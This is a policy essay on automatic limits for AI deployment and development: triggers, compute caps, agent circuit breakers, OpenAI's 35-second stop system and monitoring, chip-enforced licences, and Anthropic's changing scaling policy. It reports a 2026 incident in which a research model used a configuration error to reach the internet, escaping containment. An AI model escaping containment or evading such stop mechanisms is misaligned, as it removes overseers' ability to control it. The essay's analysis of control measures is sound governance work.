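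Labour-market triggers have a similar problem. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, estimates that existing automatic stabilisers respond within six months, while new transfer programmes take one to three years. But it describes the stabilisers as "calibrated for cyclical, not structural, displacement". In the simulations, the slump deepens roughly in proportion to the delay. Chen designed the model to explore a severe case, and its median run ends without a crisis, but the distinction between cyclical and structural losses doesn't depend on the model. A trigger based on the change in unemployment would lift the limit once the rate stopped rising, even if it had settled at 9 per cent, allowing AI supply to grow before the labour market had recovered.

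For dangers that depend on what a model can do, the condition for lifting a limit should depend on the model's safeguards. Model X could leave its strictest controls after more independent testing and a better robustness score, even if its capabilities stayed the same. The release condition in the July text of the FRONTIER Act works similarly. This gives a developer something useful to do to get a limit lifted, but it also makes lifting the limit depend on tests the developer has a strong incentive to pass.

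A throttle can also satisfy its own release condition. If a rule caps inference volume when it grows too fast, the cap will push growth below L regardless of demand. The limit then comes off, the waiting demand returns, and the trigger fires again. A wider gap between H and L won't fix this, because the cap can hold growth at zero. The rule needs either a release indicator that the limit doesn't control, such as completed safety work or the labour market's recovery, or a cap that loosens in small steps so that officials can see how much demand has built up.

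## What can be limited and how fast a limit takes effect

Even a well-timed trigger achieves little if the limit takes months to apply, or if the company can make up for it elsewhere. The table lists the main kinds of limit, with rough estimates of how long each takes to apply for a deployer that has already built the controls.

| Limit | What changes | Who changes it | Time to take effect | Cost to people who depend on the service |
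|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on requests, tokens or users | Account settings | Deployer | Minutes | Slow or refused requests; none if only new accounts are frozen |
| Staged release | The list of customers with access to a new model | Deployer | At once, but only before general release | Small, since they keep the older model |
| Restriction on agents | Tools, running time, number of agents | Deployer, or the operator of a market for agents | Minutes to hours | Automated jobs may stop halfway |
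| Restriction on a sector | Who may use the model for a given purpose | Deployer, after checking its customers | Weeks | Total loss for that sector, none for others |
| Reserved shares of computing power | Which work the chips do | Deployer, with auditors checking | Days to weeks | Depends on whether customers or research get the reserved share |
| Charge that rises with use | Price | Tax authority, through the deployer's or customer's bills | One billing period, then months for behaviour to change | Higher bills |
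| Full suspension | All access | Deployer or cloud provider | Seconds to hours | Total loss |

### Caps, staged release and bans on particular uses

Deployers already meter use for billing, so they can lower a cap by changing a setting. The choice of unit matters more, because customers can easily get round a cap on users or requests by doing more work with each one. A cap on tokens or chip hours is harder to evade.

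The harm depends on how close customers are to the limit. If they use 90 per cent of their limit and it falls by a fifth, about 11 per cent of their work has to wait or go elsewhere. An even cut gives a hospital's records system no priority over a student's essay, so lawmakers would need to list protected users before the trigger fires. Otherwise officials will write the list during the emergency, as the US Treasury did with the conditions for its 2020 relief money.

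Staged release disrupts users least, because nobody has yet built anything on the new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A capability threshold can also govern staged release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and that it needed stronger safeguards for release. A throttle could make the stages more automatic, for instance by letting the number of customers double each month unless an indicator was above its threshold. Once a model is on general sale, though, reversing the release means taking it away from people who use it.

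A deployer can remove an agent's web access or its ability to run code as quickly as it can lower a cap. The harm is harder to predict, since a job that stops halfway through moving a company's database may do more damage than one that never started. Restricting use in a sector is slower because the deployer has to find out what its customers do, and some of them resell the model to others.

### Circuit breakers for agents that trade with each other

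*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic limits for large networks of agents. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents that hand work to one another, rather than in a single model. For example, one agent might produce a financial report by getting others to find a company's filings, extract the figures and analyse them. The proposal would confine such agents to a monitored market that has controlled connections to the outside world and circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges.

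A circuit breaker could trip when transactions between agents rise rapidly, when one group of agents takes an abnormal share of resources, or when agents create new tools unusually fast. The mildest response is to raise the cost of each transaction automatically, or to limit how often particular agents or one part of the market can send requests. The strongest is to pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. Full operation resumes after an analysis has identified the problem and, if necessary, the operator has contained it.

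Raising transaction costs is a good first step because it barely affects users who send few messages. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 100,000 messages an hour pays $100, while one that sends 50 pays 5 cents.

Other controls deal with sudden growth in capability. If an agent creates new agents too quickly, takes too much computing power or abruptly does much better on benchmark tasks, the market could quarantine it and impose strict quotas. In an emergency, the operator could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

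The design tightens limits automatically and loosens them only after an investigation, which seems right for fast-moving failures. But Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and report no trial. The breakers also need an operator who can see every transaction, and agents that deal with each other over the open internet have no such operator. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because it may have passed parts of its job to other agents, which the operator would also have to trace and stop. Someone must also decide in advance which activity counts as essential.

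### How fast a full stop can be

Withdrawing a model is technically simple for a company that hosts it, but it disrupts users more than any other limit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left Anthropic's customers without them for several weeks.

The fastest stop that a frontier developer has described applies to research jobs, not to customers. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the stop works. Monitoring software sends the job's ID number to the central system. The next time the job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check the job's permission and refuse. The stop can take up to 35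 seconds because those computers keep temporary copies of the permissions. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again.

Refusing by default is sensible for research, but in a customer-facing service it would mean that a fault in the control system caused an outage for everyone. OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw models from customers.

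With a switch this fast, most of the delay comes from deciding to use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the 35-second switch accounts for about 1 per cent of the delay. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

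OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically, without a new decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November safety statement. This rule is practical because the indicator needs no averaging and a false alarm interrupts only one job. A false alarm that cut off a million customers would be much more serious. The switch also has to work when needed, and an earlier stop mechanism failed during an incident in September (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)).

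### OpenAI's pauses were decisions

OpenAI twice paused much larger parts of its work in 2026, and both times people made the decision. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The pause came shortly after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI said it needed the time to strengthen monitoring and security, and no published rule set the length of the pause.

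The second pause followed an escape that TechSpot dates to 20 September. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that training had resumed.

OpenAI's safety policy contains something like a trigger. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes its promise to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But people have to judge whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. Axios reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause like the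 one in August because it believed its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. A common trigger would have made both companies apply the same test, though that test would not necessarily have been better.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a stronger default, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If strictly enforced, this would be a lapse-by-default rule, because a run without the documents would stop.

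### The computing power that a throttle frees

Both of OpenAI's pauses restricted training and testing but let customers keep using the models they had. A deployment throttle restricts customer use but leaves training and testing alone. This is a serious problem because customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so the chips a throttle frees could go to research.

Suppose a developer uses 60 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 40 per cent for research and training. A throttle that cuts customer use by a fifth frees 12 per cent of the total. If the developer moves all of it to research and training, their share grows from 40 to 52 per cent of the total, an increase of 30 per cent. The next model would then arrive sooner, although the limit was meant to give society more time.

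The company might not gain much from the freed capacity. Lower sales leave less money for new chips, and a data centre set up to serve customers may be poorly suited to a large training run. But reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, which is inference, so the company could quickly use much of the freed capacity for that.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a limit that works in the opposite way. The proposal responded to Pacing the Frontier, the July statement by AI company employees, which called for an international effort to develop pacing tools but did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures the day after publication, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

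About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered some options. The central one would require each frontier company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research will also advance capabilities, about as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would. For the developer in the example, capabilities research would fall from 40 per cent of computing power to an effective 10 per cent.

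Because companies must publish the results, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company could use the 25 per cent to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results too. The group would set the share at 5 per cent at first and raise it if the disclosure rules worked.

Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on customer data. Otherwise a friendly customer could run practice tasks on the 70 per cent and send the results back as training data. Independent auditors with employee-level access would check how each company divides its chips. OpenAI began a pilot of outside assessors in November, but *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not that division.

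The government would measure capability, perhaps with an index like the ECI, and use the results to adjust the shares. If capability was rising too fast, it could raise the minimum share for customers. At 100 per cent the plan becomes a pause on frontier training, although companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could still make models run more efficiently. The plan has no formula linking the score to the shares, so it is guided discretion at most. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, and it thinks time is worth more later.

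The plan would be counterproductive as a throttle triggered by job losses. A company short of customers would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle to meet the 70 per cent minimum, and lower prices would spread AI through workplaces faster. Whether to limit customers' use or protect it depends on which danger the trigger is meant to detect, and the same limit cannot address both dangers.

Another option in the plan would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. This is closer to a true automatic stabiliser, because it needs no trigger and its effect grows with the speed of progress. If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the delay keeps researchers about 10 points behind the frontier. At 20 points a year, it keeps them 15 points behind. Auditors could check the date easily, but they would have to decide which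 uses of a model count as AI research.

### Would a cap on total computing power help?

A cap on everything a company runs would limit how much research capacity it could add, but the company would still choose how to divide the total between customers and research. Suppose the developer with 60 units for customers and 40 for research faces a throttle that limits customers to 48 and a second rule that limits the total to 88. If it serves customers up to their limit, research stays at 40. But it could serve them only 38 and raise research to 50. It would lose revenue, which a company close to a breakthrough might accept.

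A cap on customer use is more reliable when combined with a separate cap on internal use. Chips freed when the throttle tightens must then stand idle or go to approved work, such as published safety research. This is a bigger intervention than a deployment throttle first appears to be, because someone has to inspect how the company uses its own machines.

A cap on computing power also gets looser as software improves, because the same chips do more work. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement left a large stock of computing power unused, progress could be very rapid once the agreement ended. That risk is another reason to loosen a throttle in steps.

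How fast a cap takes effect depends on whether it applies to existing chips or new ones. A company can switch off existing chips within hours. Limiting the supply of new chips, which the AI Futures Project also lists as an option, would take much longer to affect the total number in use.

### A charge instead of a cap

A government could raise the price of using AI and let customers decide what to give up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, calculate the right charge for one kind of harm. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same market, and their customers include the workers they employ. A firm that automates a task saves s, the gap between the wage and the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then has less to spend, and the firms together lose sales of

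ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage for the task, η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products. The firms divide the market equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. Its competitors lose the remaining ℓ(1 − 1/N). A tax of that amount on each automated task makes the firm bear the full loss.

With ten firms, each bears a tenth of the loss ℓ it causes, so the tax is 0.9ℓ. Suppose the wage is $100 and the AI costs $30, so a firm saves $70 per task. If workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. The firm bears $3.50 of this, and the tax is $31.50.

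Suppose each further task is harder to automate, with an extra cost that rises steadily from zero for the first task to $100 for the last. Without the tax, a firm gains $70 − $3.50 = $66.50 per task before that extra cost, so it automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks. With the tax, it gains $35 per task and stops at 35 per cent. The ten firms' combined profit is highest at that level, so every firm does better than it would without the tax, provided the government returns the revenue to them.

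A charge set by this formula would partly adjust itself, as income tax does. If retraining raised the share of lost pay that is replaced from 30 to 80 per cent, ℓ would fall to $10 and the tax to $9. Benefits for displaced workers also lower the tax in the model because they raise η. A basic income paid to everyone does not, since a firm receives the extra sales whether or not it automates.

The formula depends on a model that the paper does not test against data. In the basic version, the owners of firms spend none of their gains on the firms' products, which makes the loss of demand larger. The benchmark is the firms' own profit, so the tax on a monopolist is zero however many people it dismisses. If AI also raises output per task, firms automate partly to take customers from each other, and the tax has to be higher. N is the number of competing employers, not AI developers. The tax authority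 also needs to know how many tasks each employer has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records could provide a usable approximation, but those records would be a weak basis for monthly adjustments.

The choice between a cap and a charge depends on the harm. A cap fixes the amount of AI work but leaves its price uncertain, and a charge does the reverse. If a model might help someone build a weapon, a cap is better, because misjudging how customers will respond to a price could be disastrous. For job losses that mount gradually, a charge lets the customers who value the service most keep it, though they are also the customers who can pay most, which might exclude a small clinic.

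The effect of a charge also depends on what the government charges for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers electricity, reserved data-centre capacity and revenue, among other possibilities. Utilities already measure electricity, and Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Separating the electricity used for AI from that used for other computing is harder, and companies may move the work abroad. But a charge on electricity or chip hours would cover training as well as customer use, whereas a charge only on tokens sold would encourage developers to move chips to research, as a cap on deployment does.

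A tax would be a poor emergency measure because it is slow to introduce and slow to change behaviour. It does have a political advantage in America, since Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax measures by a simple majority, while many other kinds of regulation need more votes in the Senate.

### Limits built into chips

A government that doesn't trust companies to apply a limit could require chips that enforce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. A chip could stop after a set number of operations. It could need a digital licence that runs out after a certain amount of work, which wouldn't require a permanent connection to the regulator. Or the manufacturer could build chips into fixed groups that are hard to combine into a larger cluster.

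The expiring licence would build a lapse-by-default rule into the chips, which would stop if the regulator did nothing. Fixed groups of chips are less useful for throttling deployment, because a company needs a large cluster for a big training run but can serve customers from many small groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their scheme mainly to prevent dangerous training runs.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the technology for dozens of possible controls in July 2025. Limits enforced by special chip hardware or by software got the lowest rating, which means that they had no working prototypes or that important parts remained undefined. Controls that act on a whole data centre, such as kill switches, got the highest rating, which means that they faced no technological obstacle. Barnett and colleagues call the ratings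 preliminary. They work at MIRI, which wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development.

Even a finished design would take time to have much effect, because existing chips would lack it. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, even if every new chip had the mechanism starting today, chips without it would still make up a tenth of capacity after two years. For the next few years, a regulator that wants an independent switch would do better to work through data-centre operators, who can already cut off a customer's machines.

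### Leakage to rivals, downloadable models and other countries

Many business users can switch AI suppliers by changing a few lines of code, so a throttle on a single deployer could shift work to other suppliers within days and reduce the total very little. Customers may also respond to an industry-wide throttle by switching to models outside the rules. If the throttle removes 100 units of work from the models it covers and customers move 60 of them to models it doesn't cover, the total falls by 40.

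Some of that work would go to models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall downloaded copies or lower their request caps. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions on open release as technically ready, but a restriction has to be in place before the release. Afterwards, a government can pressure the large data centres that host the model, but someone with enough chips of their own can keep running it.

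How easily users can avoid a limit by switching models depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. An employer who wants to automate customer service may find that a free model several months behind the best one is good enough, so many employers could get around a throttle meant to slow job losses. If the danger comes from an ability that only the newest models have, few users can avoid the limit this way until other developers catch up.

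The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China in AI by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers would slow down too, because they get much of their progress from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On these estimates, a throttle lasting a few weeks would risk little of the lead, while one lasting two years could lose all of it. The group says America could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That would add a release condition based on China's progress, which is harder to measure than anything a regulator can inspect at home.

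## Keeping a commitment once it starts to hurt

A government or company can easily agree to a throttle while the trigger looks remote. Once the throttle restricts what they want to do, they may prefer to drop it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where a plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

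Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* sets out the problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government announces that it won't pay for levees there, and people would stay away if they believed this. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so a sensible government builds the levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see a breach, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules could take effect two years after Congress passed them.

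AI customers can behave like the people on the flood plain. A hospital that expects the government to lift any limit within days has little reason to keep a fallback for its AI records system. The more customers go without a fallback, the more harm a limit does and the more likely the government is to lift it.

A deployer can have good reason to promise a limit and still have good reason to break the promise once the trigger fires. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a week and promises to cut its supply by a fifth for ten weeks if a trigger fires. Keeping the promise would cost $2 billion in revenue. If the trigger has a 10 per cent chance of firing, the expected cost is $200 million, so the promise is worth making if it brings $300 million in goodwill from regulators and customers. Once the trigger fires, the company has already received that goodwill. If breaking the promise would cost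 $500 million in lost reputation, the company is $1.5 billion better off breaking it. A fine larger than that would remove the incentive, but if weekly revenue doubled, the fine would have to exceed $3.5 billion.

Tax and benefit stabilisers mostly avoid this problem because paying people is popular during a recession. But a throttle tied to AI usage or capability would take effect when customers want AI most and deployers earn most from it. Fiscal rules that take money away are better precedents, and Congress has tried several.

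### What Congress can fix in advance

American law allows Congress to decide in advance what will happen if some event occurs, which lawyers call contingent legislation. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the President found that an exporting country charged unreasonable duties on American goods, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties that Congress had already set would apply. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and that the President, as the "mere agent of the law-making department", only established that the event had happened.

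*J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed more room for judgement. Congress had told the President to adjust import duties by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court held that Congress may leave such calculations to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. It applied the same test in 2025, when it upheld a federal charge on telephone companies. So Congress could probably set a throttle's trigger and formula and let an agency work out the size of each cut.

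Congress has less freedom in choosing who applies the rule. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 required across-the-board spending cuts whenever the projected federal deficit exceeded a yearly target. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, calculated the cuts, and the President had to order exactly those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (July 1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement 7–2. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It did not rule against automatic cuts as such.

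GAO could therefore audit the indicator for an AI throttle but could not issue the figure that binds the executive. A body such as the Commerce Department would have to issue it. Congress could also tie a company's legal duty directly to a published statistic, leaving officials little to do except enforce that duty.

The Constitution allows an automatic limit but does almost nothing to keep it in place. None of these cases prevents a later Congress from repealing the rule by an ordinary majority.

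### Deficit targets that moved

After the *Bowsher* ruling, Congress passed the cuts for 1986 as an ordinary law. In September 1987 it gave the job of triggering cuts to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It also raised the deficit targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The table compares the targets with the deficits in OMB's historical tables, in billions of dollars.

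| Financial year | Original target | Target after 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.6 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221.0 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269.2 |

The deficit exceeded every target, largely because the act based cuts on the forecast deficit rather than the actual one. If OMB projected in the autumn that the coming year's deficit would be within $10 billion of the target, no cuts followed, even if the deficit later turned out higher. An administration could therefore avoid cuts by assuming faster growth or lower interest rates. Congress also moved a military payday from one financial year to another, which changed when the spending counted but not the amount.

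By the autumn of 1990, the economy was weakening and the government was paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks. The automatic cuts for 1991 would have exceeded $80 billion. Nobody wanted to carry them out, and in November Congress replaced the deficit targets with caps on annual spending and a requirement that new tax cuts and benefits be offset elsewhere in the budget. The new rules held up better, at least until the budget went into surplus in 1998. Congress controls annual spending, but the deficit also depends on the economy, so Congress could miss a deficit target without having done anything wrong.

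The original act's threat of cuts may have helped reduce the deficit, which fell by almost a third between 1986 and 1989. But the threatened cuts were so severe that the threat stopped being credible when the gap grew large. A throttle that shut off half of a deployer's supply in one step would probably fail for the same reason.

### A formula that Congress overrode 17 times

Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had a rule with a different weakness. In 1997 Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that set a target for total spending on doctors' services based on economic growth, the number of patients and a few other factors. If spending since the scheme began exceeded the target, the fee for each service fell the next year.

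The formula cut fees by about 5 per cent in 2002. Congress blocked or reversed every later cut, and by the usual count it passed 17 laws to do so between 2003 and 2014. Because the target was cumulative, these laws mostly postponed the cuts. The cut due on 1 April 2015 had grown to 21 per cent, and on 16 April the President signed a law that repealed the formula.

Each override was public, temporary and legally simple. Doctors' groups lobbied hard each time, while the taxpayers who would have gained from a cut barely noticed. The formula also gave doctors no reason to limit services, since the fee cut was the same whether they ordered few tests or many. Congress paid for most of the overrides with savings elsewhere, so the rule had some effect on total spending even though it failed to control fees.

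A throttle should therefore not carry over the cuts that an override prevents. If lawmakers suspend a 10 per cent cut for three years running, the rule should resume with a cut of 10 per cent, not 30. Otherwise each override makes the next one more likely. An ECI threshold that rises on a fixed schedule has this flaw, because it counts all growth since the starting date, including growth while the limit was suspended.

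### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before any state law required them. Most of these frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine gave conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

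Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

One of the policy's thresholds did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, which includes filters for requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. This is evidence that a voluntary trigger can work under uncertainty. But Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, so the episode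 doesn't show what a company would do if a safeguard cost it several months of sales.

Other thresholds changed before they could bind. The 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify ASL-3. In October 2024 it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, which left the decision about safeguards more to the company's judgment.

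The same update extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest round was three days late and argues that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That may be correct, but a company can relax a deadline it set for itself much more easily than one it owes to somebody else.

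The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives two ways to cross it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities advance at double both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace of the past, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

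The July revision settled a borderline case in the company's favour. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. The definition fits that purpose but leaves plenty of room for dispute. METR's October estimate that the pace had roughly doubled is too uncertain to settle whether that part of the test has been met.

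The policy may have triggered again since then. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item that relies on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market debut in November.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

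Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

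These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Version 3.4 therefore makes delay depend on where competitors stand. The first commitment below applies only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research or are about to. The second applies only to models that have already crossed it.

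| Competitors' position | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
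| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay |
| At least one is close behind with weak safeguards | None |

The table's last row is inferred from the gaps between the other rows, and describes the situation that Anthropic treats as likely in its own argument. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

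Like Anthropic, OpenAI had a rival clause. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, say publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, replies that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

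Both are right about the text, and the concession matters more than the defence. Employees, customers and legislators had reason to give Anthropic credit for a firm promise, and a promise it can revise when rivals fall short is much weaker. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic acted from foresight or temptation. Anthropic says it acted before the conflict with rivals had arisen, but two weeks earlier it had reported that ruling out the automated-research threshold for its newest model was becoming "increasingly difficult".

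Anthropic could easily change the policy again. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

### A costly delay without a trigger

The company has since shown that it will accept some setbacks that no rule requires. In late November, Amodei called for legislation to slow AI development and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One was to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*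 (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

No incident or threshold triggered Anthropic's delay, and the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors do reward caution, keeping a promise may cost less than the $2 billion throttle example implies. The delay is also smaller than it sounds because, as *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) notes, Anthropic did not pause its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time.

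A second step is closer to an automatic limit. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait doesn't depend on a forecast of danger, but Anthropic decides which models count and can end the experiment whenever it likes.

### What a joint pause would need

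Anthropic had set out its conditions for a larger slowdown on 4 June 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced frontier laboratories, rules on what would trigger and lift the pause, and someone to oversee it. A single company could pause more easily, but this would mostly change who was in the lead.

The participants would also need a way to check on each other. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Whoever carried on while the others paused could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that there is time for it.

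These are sensible conditions, and they cover most of the parts of a throttle, but Anthropic gave no specifics for any of them. A company that says it will pause if others do, without naming the trigger, has promised very little, because it can always reject the eventual terms as inadequate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027. The framework would be an advance if it named an indicator, a threshold and a release condition that Anthropic would accept once named competitors had signed too.

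The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This let a country ratify without the risk of being bound alone. An agreement among AI laboratories could similarly start when companies with, say, 80 per cent of frontier computing power had joined. It would still need inspections, and a rival outside the agreement could undermine it.

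### When the means of enforcement disappear

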